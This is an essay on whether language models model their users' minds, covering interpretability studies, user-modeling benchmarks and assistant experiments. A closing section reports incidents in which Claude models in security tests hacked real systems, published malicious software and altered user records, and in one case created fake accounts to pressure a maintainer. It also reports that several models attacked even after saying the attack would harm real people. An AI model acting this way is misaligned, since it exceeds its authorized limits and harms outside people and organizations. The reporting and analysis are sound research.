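Psychologists use outdated photographs to test whether a task about false beliefs requires thinking about minds. Like a false belief, a photograph can be out of date. If a food truck moves after someone photographs it, the picture still shows it in the old place. In brain scans, a region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Researchers usually take this as evidence that people have a specialized mechanism for thinking about minds, although some dispute it.

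Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked for machinery specialized for theory of mind in language models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B, which Prakash and colleagues had also studied. In one of their belief stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and its owner later moves it to Juniper Lane, with or without her seeing. In the photograph stories, someone takes a picture before or after the move. A third task uses Python code. After the line `b = a.copy()`, `b` is a separate list that keeps its old values when the program changes `a`. After `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so `b` changes too.

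The researchers compared pairs of prompts. In some pairs, they differed only in whether the belief, photograph or list was out of date. In others, they differed only in the correct answer, and in the rest, in both. For each of Qwen's 1,920 attention heads, the researchers copied the head's output from one prompt into the other and measured how much the answer shifted. This showed which heads mattered for each kind of difference.

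In the belief stories, the heads that responded to an outdated belief were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that responded to the correct answer were in layers 36 to 46. The two profiles correlated at only 0.26. Their sum correlated at 0.98 with the profile for pairs that differed in both ways. The network seems to detect that Alice's belief is out of date and then retrieve the location that goes with it.

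The same heads produced much of this effect in all three tasks. The table gives the correlations between profiles, counting only the heads that shifted the answer in the expected direction.

| Tasks compared | Detecting that something is out of date | Fetching the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and photographs | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Beliefs and code | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Photographs and code | 0.85 | 0.73 |

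For detection, false beliefs resembled copied lists more than photographs. This would surprise anyone who expected a mechanism specific to minds.

The same heads could still carry a different signal in each task. To test this, Sahin and colleagues chose 22 heads that detected outdated beliefs and steered them with directions taken from each task. They measured the effect in *logits* (one logit multiplies the odds of one answer against the other by about 2.7). In the belief stories, the direction from the belief task shifted the answer by 20.9 logits more than a random direction did, compared with 23.2 for the direction from the photograph task and 15.6 for the one from the code task. The photograph direction worked slightly better even though the belief direction had the advantage of being derived from the test prompts.

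Transfer is weaker the other way. In the photograph task, the direction from beliefs had 68 percent of the effect of the task's own direction, and the direction from code had 23 percent. In the code task, the direction from beliefs had 36 percent and the direction from photographs had 39 percent. Some of the signal is common to all three tasks, but part of it seems specific to each task.

In a further experiment, the researchers added the difference between false-belief and true-belief activations just before the layers that fetch the answer. When Alice had seen the truck move, this made the attention heads in those layers attend more to Elm Avenue, as if she had missed the move. Subtracting the difference in false-belief stories had the opposite effect. The model's answers changed less than its attention did. With these changes, it named the old location in 31 percent of the true-belief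 stories and the new one in only 5 percent of the false-belief stories. The difference therefore helps direct the model's attention, but it isn't the only influence on the answer.

These results count against the idea that Qwen had only memorized stories like the Sally-Anne task, because memorizing those stories wouldn't explain how it handles Python lists. Sahin and colleagues caution that other parts of the network may still be specific to beliefs. They used only three simple story templates and didn't test desires, intentions or beliefs about beliefs. They found similar heads for beliefs and photographs in a second model, Gemma-2-27B, but didn't run the steering experiments on it.

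The experiment also hints at where such parts might be. In Qwen, 49 heads reliably affected detection in the belief stories, compared with 19 in the photograph stories, although differences in the number of prompts may explain some of this. The researchers also changed activations only at the end of each prompt, when the network may already have computed what Alice could see. Photographs and lists don't require that step, and GPT-4 often failed it when Pi and colleagues asked about transparent bags.

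### What models represent about their users

Unlike a principal, who is the person typing the request, Noor and Alice are characters in stories. *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) points out that earlier research on the internal mechanisms of theory of mind focused on third-person stories. Most studies of how models represent users have instead looked at what kind of person the user seems to be.

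Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat 13B. The best probes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time on conversations in which language models played users from each group. Their dashboard shows users the probes' estimates during a chat and lets them change how the model represents them.

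The representations affected what the model said. Asked about transportation to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set its representation of the user's status to low, it said there were no direct flights. The user would have been better served if the model hadn't acted on that representation. Across 30 questions for each attribute, GPT-4 could match 93 to 100 percent of the altered answers to the kind of user the researchers had set. As in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the probes that read the model's representations most accurately weren't the best for steering its answers.

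Probes trained on users who are playing a part may not work on real users. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained some probes on prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user and others on natural conversations, using the model's own answers about the user as labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probes trained on cues scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. The probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on that kind of text and 0.58 to 0.72 on the prompts with cues, so their scores fell far less when the text changed.

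To find out whether such information affects a model, Holmov and colleagues compressed its activations after a conversation into 128 numbers and inserted them into a second copy that hadn't been given the conversation. They trained the compression so that the second copy would give the same answers about the user as the first. In Llama-3.1-8B, altering the 128 numbers changed 78 percent of the answers about a chosen attribute, compared with 21 percent when they steered the original activations. But altering the numbers also changed 37 percent of the answers about other attributes, so the model's representations of the user's attributes aren't fully separate. Changing what the model inferred about the user's intentions could also make it refuse harmful requests less often.

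Their 13 attributes include the user's emotional state and trust in AI, but none is a belief about a particular fact. A model could get all 13 right without representing whether the woman has read the failure notice.

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organization Transluce, presents *decoders* trained to describe what a model has inferred about its user. A decoder is a language model that takes another model's activations as input. The decoders did better than asking the model directly, worked in new contexts, and predicted how the model's behavior would change when the researchers edited its activations. One example in the report is an assistant that infers a user is paranoid and then reinforces unfounded fears.

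*Enhancing Conversational Agents with Theory of Mind* (Jafari, Hua and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to what an assistant needs, because it studies what people want. The researchers had Llama 3 models process real negotiations over food, water and firewood, then tried to read each side's priorities from the activations. Using the middle layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, a decoder got both negotiators right 46 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for a simple probe. But the decoder is itself a language model, so it may have worked out some of the priorities from traces of the conversation in the activations, rather than reading priorities the first model had already worked out. When the researchers steered the model using beliefs, desires and intentions, other language models preferred its replies 63 percent of the time. That suggests this information can improve replies, but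 not that the model normally uses it to write them.

The woman's case also requires an assistant to keep her belief separate from its own information. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with users' incorrect opinions 63.7 percent of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert changed this rate by at most 4.4 percentage points, although an expert's opinion should usually count for more. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) interprets such agreement as a model treating a user's claim as stronger evidence than it is. If the woman says that the new backup is done and her assistant comes to represent it as done, the assistant can no longer detect a mismatch between her belief and its own information.

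Representing her belief separately could also help a developer interpret her feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) makes a preliminary proposal to use a model's internal representations as a stand-in for the beliefs of people who evaluate an AI system. A developer might then learn what the evaluators value even when they misunderstood what the system did. For example, if the woman approved of the deletion because she thought the new backup was complete, her approval wouldn't count as evidence that she wanted to lose her files.

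### Whether a general mechanism is a model of a mind

An assistant might track the woman's belief with the same attention heads it uses for old photographs and copied lists. It could still have a model of her mind. The structural test requires separate representations of her beliefs, her desires and the facts, but those parts can have other uses too, just as a shop's computer can keep accurate accounts with the same circuits it uses to number pages. A mechanism that distinguishes a belief from the facts and affects the answer is part of such a model.

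New cases could also test whether the mechanism depends on a story's subject. If it doesn't, it should work for an old floor plan, a saved copy of a web page or a manager who missed a meeting. Training a model on copied lists might improve its answers about false beliefs, and disabling the shared heads should make it worse at both tasks. If beliefs have a separate mechanism, researchers should be able to damage one ability while leaving the other largely intact.

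But a belief can be false without being out of date. Alice was right about the food truck until it moved, and every false belief in Sahin and colleagues' stories began as a true one. The woman's belief about the new backup was never true, because she expected the copying to finish and it never did. A mechanism that only chooses between an old value and the current one could not recover her belief, because no state of the disk ever matched it.

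Two versions of the backup case could test this. In the first, the new backup finishes, the woman sees that it is complete, and a disk fault then damages it. In the second, the copying stops early, and she assumes that it finished. An assistant that treats beliefs as old snapshots should warn her more reliably in the first version. One that also models how people come to expect things should do about equally well in both. Sahin and colleagues suggest a related experiment, in which someone sees an object move and later hears, wrongly, that it is still in the old place. They also want to test stories in which two people have different information, since a signal that a belief is out of date doesn't identify who holds it.

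The gap in the evidence is bigger for desires. The best evidence about internal mechanisms concerns beliefs, and of GPT-4o's inferences, those about desires carried over least between the two worlds. An assistant that detected mismatches well but had no idea what the woman wants couldn't tell which mismatches matter. She may think that the old backup is on the second disk when it is on the third, and that the new backup is complete when it isn't. Only the mistake about the new backup is a reason not to delete the old one, because she wants to keep one good copy and doesn't care which disk it is on.

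## Experiments on assistants that model their users

Experiments on stories, games and network activity do not settle whether a model of the user makes an assistant better at following that user's requests. The most direct test is to compare the same assistant with and without a user model. Several teams have made similar comparisons, while others have worked on how to measure intent following.

### Separating what people want from how they say it

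A traveler late for a flight might ask for the fastest way to Terminal B, or complain that the terminal is far away and ask for a shortcut. Both requests have the same intent. Kunievsky and Evans (2025) propose in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* that a language model comprehends intent if it gives the same range of answers, with the same probabilities, whenever the intent is the same, and a different range when the intent changes.

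They measure this by asking why a model's answers vary. Let *v* be a numerical answer, scaled so that its total variance is 1. Let *I* be the intent and *p* the exact prompt. Then

1 = Var<sub>*I*</sub>( E[*v* | *I*] ) + E<sub>*I*</sub>[ Var<sub>*p*</sub>( E[*v* | *p*] ) ] + E[ Var( *v* | *p* ) ].

The first term is the share of the variation that comes from changes in intent. The second is the share that comes from wording. The third, called model uncertainty, is the share that remains when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly.

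For example, suppose the woman asks how many minutes she should allow for copying a backup. The table shows an assistant's average answers.

| Size of the backup | Short wording | Chatty wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 gigabytes | 24 | 36 | 30 |
| 500 gigabytes | 44 | 56 | 50 |

The averages for the two sizes are each 10 minutes from the overall average of 40, so intent contributes a variance of 10², or 100. The wording moves the answer 6 minutes either way, which contributes 36. If repeated answers to the same prompt fall 8 minutes above or below their average equally often, that contributes another 64. The total variance is 200, of which intent accounts for 50 percent, wording for 18 percent and uncertainty for 32 percent.

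Kunievsky and Evans used 24 estimation tasks about transportation, personal finance, health, logistics and social planning. They varied the intent by changing a value in the question, such as someone's income. They varied the wording by translating the question through a chain of other languages and back into English, then checked that the meaning had survived. Changes in intent explained about 20 percent of the variation in answers from the two smallest models, Llama 3B and 8B, and about 50 percent for Llama 70B, Gemma 12B and Gemma 27B.

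The larger models were also more sensitive to wording. When model uncertainty is excluded, intent accounted for more of the remaining variation in the two smallest models than in the larger ones. This doesn't mean that the smallest models understood people better, because a model that hardly responds to the question at all will hardly respond to its wording either. Kunievsky and Evans therefore combine this figure with the overall intent share in a single index, the harmonic mean of the two. In the backup example, the two figures are 74 and 50 percent and the index is 0.60. The index was higher for the larger models, but Llama 70B scored only slightly higher than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma.

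The method is useful for finding assistants that respond to how people talk, which could disadvantage people who write in a second language. But a program that picked out the number in each question and ignored every other word could get a perfect score. So could a model whose answers were consistently wrong, since the method measures only consistency.

The definition also assigns a single intent to each prompt. If the prompt shows whether the woman opened the failure notice, her two versions of "delete the old backup" count as different prompts, and a developer could measure whether the assistant distinguishes them. But if she learned of the failure by phone and the prompt doesn't show it, the same prompt has two possible intents, and the method can't represent the difference.

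### Users who are mistaken

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Words*, study users whose beliefs differ from the facts. They point out that research on unclear requests usually treats what users say as incomplete but reliable. In their formal setup, the world is in some true state that the user can't fully see. She has a goal *g* and a belief *b*, which gives a probability to each possible state *s*. She tends to choose actions that would serve her goal if her belief were right:

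*P*(*a* | *g*, *b*) ∝ exp( E<sub>*s* ~ *b*</sub>[ *Q*(*s*, *a*; *g*) ] ),

where *Q* is how useful action *a* would be in state *s*. The assistant sees what she observed, *o*, her goal, and her actions with their results, *τ*. It then works backward to her belief:

*P*(*b* | *o*, *g*, *τ*) ∝ *P*(*τ* | *o*, *g*, *b*) × *P*(*b* | *o*, *g*).

Suppose an assistant starts with even odds that the woman knows her new backup failed. She then spends ten minutes tidying old files without restarting the backup. If people who think the backup is complete do this 80 percent of the time, and people who know it failed do it 20 percent of the time, the assistant should now be 80 percent sure that she is mistaken.

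The benchmark, SynchToM, contains 390 cases about software, education, personal preferences and cultural differences. Language models wrote the cases and simulated the users. In one case, a cook making Chinese hot pot tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water because he thinks the paste is a soup base. InternLM, a small open model, suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to make it dissolve. GPT-5 told him that the paste is a dipping sauce.

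Ruan and colleagues gave 11 models a user's request along with zero, five or ten turns of the user's earlier actions. Another language model graded their answers against checklists covering the user's belief, the user's background and the solution. The table shows GPT-5's scores out of 100.

| Type of case | Belief, no turns | Belief, ten turns | Solution, no turns | Solution, ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
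| Preferences | 42.2 | 61.3 | 38.8 | 81.0 |
| Culture | 70.8 | 81.4 | 51.2 | 73.0 |
| Software | 68.4 | 70.2 | 39.9 | 69.4 |
| Education | 58.7 | 64.6 | 56.7 | 68.1 |

In the software cases, seeing the user's actions raised GPT-5's solution score by almost 30 points but its belief score by less than 2. The extra turns show how the system responded to each attempted repair, so they contain evidence about the fault as well as the user. GPT-5 probably used them mainly to find the fault.

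Ruan and colleagues tested whether knowing the user's mind helps by telling three models the user's true belief and background. The models' solutions improved. When the researchers instead gave the models another user's belief and background, the solutions were worse than with no such information. The models therefore use a description of the user when they have one, but this doesn't establish that they infer one when nobody supplies it.

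Every user in SynchToM firmly believes something false, so the benchmark would not penalize a model for assuming that all users are mistaken. Such a model would resemble o1, which did well on false beliefs and badly on true ones. Before using this benchmark for the backup case, a developer would need to add users with true beliefs, such as the woman who has read the notice and wants the customer's records erased.

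### Training on mistaken users

Ruan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on 6,522 similar cases. Identifying the user's belief counted for 25 percent of the reward, describing the user's background for 25 percent, solving the problem for 40 percent, and using the right format for 10 percent. The team left cultural cases out of the training, so scores on those cases show whether the improvement carries over to an unfamiliar subject. The table shows solution scores before and after training.

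| Type of case | No turns | Five turns | Ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 23.9 → 24.9 | 58.4 → 59.9 | 65.6 → 68.0 |
| Education | 38.4 → 38.5 | 48.4 → 53.5 | 54.0 → 56.7 |
| Software | 21.8 → 19.1 | 37.8 → 40.2 | 48.1 → 50.5 |
| Culture (not in training) | 23.8 → 13.6 | 38.4 → 42.1 | 41.9 → 48.0 |

With ten turns, the largest gain was in culture, the subject the model hadn't trained on. But the model's belief score in those cases fell slightly, from 54.9 to 54.3, and its score for describing the user's background fell from 28.3 to 21.8. These scores give no evidence that the gain came from a better model of the user. With no turns, its cultural solutions became much worse.

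The experiment compares the trained model only with the original one, so it can't show whether the rewards for modeling the user mattered. Testing that would require a third model, trained on the same cases but rewarded only for solutions. The gains are also small given how much graders disagree. The model that graded the answers gave the same solution score as GPT-5.2 only half the time, although the two were within one point of each other in 88 percent of cases.

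The researchers also tried a method that needs no training. Three small models each inferred the user's belief and background, and Qwen3-8B received the inferences that the group selected. Its solution score rose by up to 12 points on culture and 2.6 on preferences. With ten turns, it rose by about 1.5 points on software and education.

Jafari and colleagues also supplied information that an assistant would normally have to infer when they steered Llama 3 models with beliefs, desires and intentions during negotiations. The win rate was 63 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model and 67 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model, where 50 percent would mean no difference. But the models that acted as judges chose the reply that better matched what the human negotiator actually said next, and in the tests of intentions, the researchers had steered the model using the labeled intention of that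 same human reply. A model steered to show empathy or describe a need has an advantage in matching a reply that does so. All the conversations came from one set of negotiations over camping supplies, so the experiment also doesn't test whether the gain would carry over to other tasks.

### Working out goals from actions and words

In an older approach, researchers build the model of the user by hand. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant called CLIPS, which assumes that the user has a goal, plans how the two of them could reach it together, and tells the assistant part of the plan. For each possible goal, CLIPS calculates how likely the user would be to act as she did, and a language model estimates how likely she would be to say what she said. CLIPS combines the two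 to get a probability for each goal, then takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

In a simulated house, for example, someone puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" CLIPS infers that she wants three of each. In a puzzle with locked doors and colored gems, a player asks CLIPS to unlock a red door, and there are two. CLIPS can't determine which gem she wants, so it unlocks the door that leads to both of the likely gems.

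The table shows results on 30 of these puzzles. The literal assistant does whatever satisfies the words most easily. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, received the rules and a picture of the final position.

| Assistant | Probability given to the true goal | Share of chosen actions that were right | Length of plan, compared with CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 1.00 |
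| CLIPS using words only | 0.55 | 90% | 1.26 |
| CLIPS using actions only | 0.31 | 43% | 1.68 |
| Literal assistant | n/a | 65% | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 39% | n/a |
| People | 0.67 | 83% | n/a |

CLIPS did better than the average person, and the literal assistant took about 50 percent longer to finish. In the simulated house, CLIPS chose the right action 87 percent of the time and the literal assistant 64 percent.

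These are large effects, but the conditions suited CLIPS. It considered every possible goal in turn, which was feasible because each puzzle had only four gems. When the researchers measured how long its plans took, they replaced the person with a program that followed a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes people do. So the tests included unfamiliar puzzles but not people who plan in unfamiliar ways. CLIPS also couldn't ask questions, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list among its main limits because people ask when they are confused.

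CLIPS also has no variable for the person's beliefs and assumes that she plans from the true state of the world. If the woman asked it to delete her only complete backup, it would have to infer that losing the backup serves one of her goals. The learner in the earlier example makes the same kind of error because it assumes she always knows the state of the disk.

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that automates some of the handwork. A language model reads a description of a situation and writes a small program that represents the agent and its surroundings, including beliefs where they matter. A separate procedure then infers the agent's mental states from its actions. The researchers tested the system on new situations by changing the rules of the gem puzzles in words, for example so that a key opens only doors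 of a different color. The system matched people's judgments better than much larger models that reasoned in words, including OpenAI's o3, and better than a version in which the language model wrote the same program but then answered the questions itself. So the explicit calculation helped, even with unfamiliar rules. However, the study measured agreement with people's judgments about an agent, and the system didn't have to help anyone.

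### A coding assistant with a memory of its user

In *ToM-SWE*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared assistants on practical software work. They took CodeAct, an agent that fixes software by writing and running code, and added a second agent that models the user. The second agent keeps records of past sessions, a summary of what the user wanted and preferred in each, and an overall profile of the user. CodeAct can consult the second agent at any point.

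The researchers tested both versions on 500 real software problems, after replacing each problem's detailed description with a vague request. GPT-5 played the user and had the full description, so an agent could ask for missing details. They told every agent to ask when unsure. They ran two tests, one without earlier sessions and one in which each user had a personality and a history. The table shows the percentage of problems that CodeAct solved running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

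| Test | Without the user model | With the user model |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier sessions | 51.9 | 63.4 |
| Personal style and 20 earlier sessions | 18.1 | 59.7 |

Some of the gain of almost 42 points in the second test may come from simply having the user's history. The researchers checked this by testing a version of CodeAct that could search the raw records of earlier sessions. It did worse than the version with the user model in every case, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it solved only 14.4 percent of the problems, compared with 18.7 percent when it had no records. In a smaller trial of 100 problems, a single agent that did both the coding and the user modeling solved 27 percent. Having the records was clearly not enough, and giving a separate agent the job of interpreting them seems to have helped.

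The earlier sessions were about other work, so they couldn't show the agent what was wrong with the software this time. They probably helped mainly by showing it how to talk to the user. Some of the simulated users would answer only one question and might refuse if an agent asked too many at once. An agent that knew this could ask for everything important in one message. One simulated user praised the agent because it "asked for all key details up front". In this test, the user model seems to have made the agent's questions more effective instead of replacing them.

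The first test is better evidence about unfamiliar users, because the agents had no history to draw on. The gain was 11.5 points, even though both versions could ask questions. But a second agent adds another round of thought about the request, which might help even without instructions to think about the user. A fair control would be a second agent of the same size, told to review the request in general terms.

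Zhou and colleagues also gave the system to 17 professional developers for three weeks. The developers accepted 74 percent of its 174 suggestions about what they wanted and used another 12 percent after changing them. This is the only one of these experiments in which an assistant modeled real users doing their own work. But the study had no comparison group, and many developers might accept a suggestion such as "keep your code edit minimal" from a system that knew nothing about them. The suggestions were also much less successful when the request was extremely vague.

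The system mostly stores preferences and habits. It could learn from the woman's past sessions that she likes short answers and always keeps two backups, but not that she hasn't read this morning's notice.

### Unfamiliar partners and more training

Training one assistant with many different people might enable it to work with anyone, without needing a model of its user. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, using programs that play a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which two players prepare and deliver onion soup.

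The difficulty is easier to see in a simpler game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and signals it to Bob with one of four letters, but every Alice has her own code. Bob gains a point for a right guess, loses one for a wrong guess, and can pass for no points. After each round he learns the number, so he could work out this Alice's code. But as the number of Alices in training grew, a Bob trained with all of them tended to settle on one strategy for everyone instead of learning to adapt.

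In the cooking game, the researchers trained ten partners and sorted them into groups that worked well together. They trained one specialist player for each group, along with networks that predict a partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion or delivering a dish. With a new partner, the system uses the specialist for the group whose predictions fit best. The researchers compared this system with a single player trained with all ten partners.

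The system that inferred intentions scored higher on average with ten partners that were new to both systems. It did at least as well as the single player in six of seven kitchens when it could see everything, and in all seven when its view was limited. Both systems improved when the researchers increased the number of training partners from 5 to 75 in the hardest kitchen, but the one that modeled its partner improved more. Within that range, training with more partners did not make up for the lack of a partner model.

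But the system got most of this benefit without representing intentions. When Ni and colleagues replaced the 44 intentions with the game's six basic actions, such as moving left, average scores were only slightly lower. Recognizing what kind of partner it had seems to have mattered more than describing what the partner wanted. The new partners were also programs, trained by the same method as the old ones but with different rewards. A system that sorts people into a few familiar kinds might do badly outside a game, where people often won't fit any of them.

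### Asking instead of modeling

An assistant could tell the woman, "The new backup stopped before it finished. Do you still want to delete the old one?" instead of asking only "Delete the old backup?" It then doesn't need to know beforehand whether she is mistaken about the new backup. If she is, she finds out in time. If she already knows and wants the customer's records erased, she says yes and the assistant erases them.

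This rule lets her overrule it, which corrects the worst fault of the rule that never deletes the last complete backup. But it interrupts her unnecessarily whenever she already knew about the failure. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that telling her about the failure gains 9 points if she is mistaken and loses 1 point if she isn't. If she is mistaken in 80 percent of cases, always telling her gains 7.0 points on average compared with deleting without telling her. An assistant that always knew what she believed would gain 7.2, so modeling her mind would add almost nothing. If she is mistaken in only 20 percent of cases, always telling her gains 1.0 point and perfect knowledge gains 1.8. A user model is worth more when her mistakes are rarer and interruptions annoy her more.

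The question also has to mention the right fact. Dozens of things may have changed on the disks since yesterday, and if the assistant listed them all, she would probably miss the one that matters. To choose it, the assistant needs some idea of what she is trying to achieve, although knowing what people usually want from backups would be enough here. A coding agent faces this problem many times in one task, and some users will answer only one question.

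These experiments provide little direct evidence about how far asking questions can replace a user model. CLIPS couldn't ask questions, and the models in SynchToM only watched. ToM-SWE comes closest, because all its agents could ask questions and the user model still helped. Telling an agent to ask when it is unsure works only if it notices that it is unsure, which is difficult when a request seems clear but rests on a mistake.

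An assistant could also combine user modeling with asking, by acting on its model of the user when its confidence is high and asking the user when it isn't. In the study with professional developers, the user-modeling agent typically reported 90 to 95 percent confidence in suggestions that people accepted, and often less, such as 70 percent, in those they rejected.

### What a user model costs

The user model in ToM-SWE required modest extra computation. An average session cost $1.08, and the user model added $0.17, or about 16 percent, when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4. With GPT-5 nano, a much cheaper model, it added only $0.02, and the system still solved 38 percent of a sample of 100 problems.

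Mistakes about the user may do more harm. The professional developers rejected 24 of the 174 suggestions, but they saw each one before the agent acted on it. If the assistant had applied its guesses silently, they might have noticed the errors only in the finished code. Ruan and colleagues' models did worse with another user's description than with none, so an assistant that confuses two people who share an account could be worse than one that keeps no user profiles. A profile can also go out of date. If the woman has approved 50 deletions without wanting to discuss them, an assistant might learn not to ask her about the next one, even if she would want to discuss it.

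Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers who store a lasting profile of a user get the user's consent, disclose what data the system keeps, keep as little as possible and let the user delete it. They suggest storing the profile on the user's device while the coding agent runs elsewhere. They also warn that others could use such profiles for manipulation or surveillance, and Jafari and colleagues raise a similar concern about systems that act on what they infer about a user's mind.

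The most useful information may be the most intrusive to collect. An assistant would have to listen to the woman's calls to know that a colleague had phoned to tell her about the failure. It could instead tell her what it found on the disk and ask whether she still wants the old backup deleted. Answering would take her a few seconds, and the assistant would need no record of her conversations.

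## Incidents and experiments in which AI systems departed from what people wanted

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers mistakenly believed that the models were working in a sealed simulation, and told them so. The models encountered evidence of the mistake that the testers had missed.

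### A false belief among the testers

Anthropic's partner Irregular built tests in which a model had to break into a fictional company's systems and find a piece of secret information. The testers told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. They didn't specify which systems it could or couldn't attack.

They didn't tell the model to leave other companies alone because they falsely believed it could reach only machines built for the exercise. A model that tracked this belief could have worked out that their silence wasn't permission. If they had known about the open connection, they would presumably have wanted the model to stop and tell them.

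People who fail the Sally-Anne task usually assume that Sally knows what they know. Here a model could make the opposite mistake and treat the testers' belief as fact, so it would detect no mismatch between that belief and reality.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation.

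An unreleased research model lost contact with its target when the target shut down on schedule. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, decided it was a replica, and broke into an unrelated system. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in its exercise. It recognized the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and downloaded and altered user records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target. It tried repeatedly to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work, and it eventually broke into an outsider's machine.

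### Evidence the models discounted

To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that the systems were real, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding history. The copies classified 79 percent of these results as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only about 1 percent as signs of the real internet. It treated 72 percent as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest. The research model showed a smaller bias. While it was considering whether the internet was real, it counted 31 percent of its observations as evidence for this, whereas a separate copy counted 66 percent.

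The testers' false statement may have contributed to this, but it can't be the whole explanation. Researchers paused the record of the incident at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88 percent of its answers. By the time it published the malicious software, it almost never did. Between those points, the testers' statement stayed the same while the evidence against it kept growing.

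Training may also have contributed. Anthropic suggests that models may be biased toward assuming they are in a simulation because many training environments are simulations. If so, they had learned a shortcut, like identifying cows by looking for grass. However, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 excused reckless acts as simulated in only about 0.025 percent of its training episodes, and did so less often as training went on.

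Mythos 5's statements about the facts became more accurate, but its behavior didn't improve. The researchers replayed the moment when it was about to commit to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then said its target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from 11 percent, but it still went ahead in about 45 percent, the same rate as without the evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the original plan. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 percent of replays.

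Opus 4.7's mistake was about permission. It said yes 89 percent of the time when researchers asked whether the company was real, and 75 percent of the time when they asked whether it was authorized to enter the system. The table shows how it behaved when researchers replayed the incident with new information.

| Information added to the record | Accessed the company's system at all | Tried to change data, get past a login or scan the system |
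|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the testers forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a large difference, while evidence that the company was real made almost none because Opus 4.7 already believed that. But the model could have inferred much about permission without being given evidence. On average, it estimated a 25 percent chance that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, which is reason enough to stop and ask. When researchers asked who had authorized it to enter a real company's system, it answered every time that nobody had.

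### Calling an attack harmful and attacking anyway

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, had a similar incident in July 2026. Its testers had deliberately given the models internet access, so the models had no false belief about the connection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code.

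Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied why. During long tasks, a model's history is periodically replaced by a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, simulating the responses to its actions, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

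After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's limits. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where they said that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on what the researchers asked the models. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

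Laboratory experiments have found a similar gap between predicting others and acting well, but here the question itself may have made a difference by directing the model's attention to the maintainer. The runs that continued the task included no such question. Across the models, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs that included an attack contained any reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, a model may have had all the information it needed but never made the judgment.

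When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, its errors favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human developer who uses such assistants would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and all of them supported the simulation conclusion. If the errors had been random, some would have supported the opposite conclusion.

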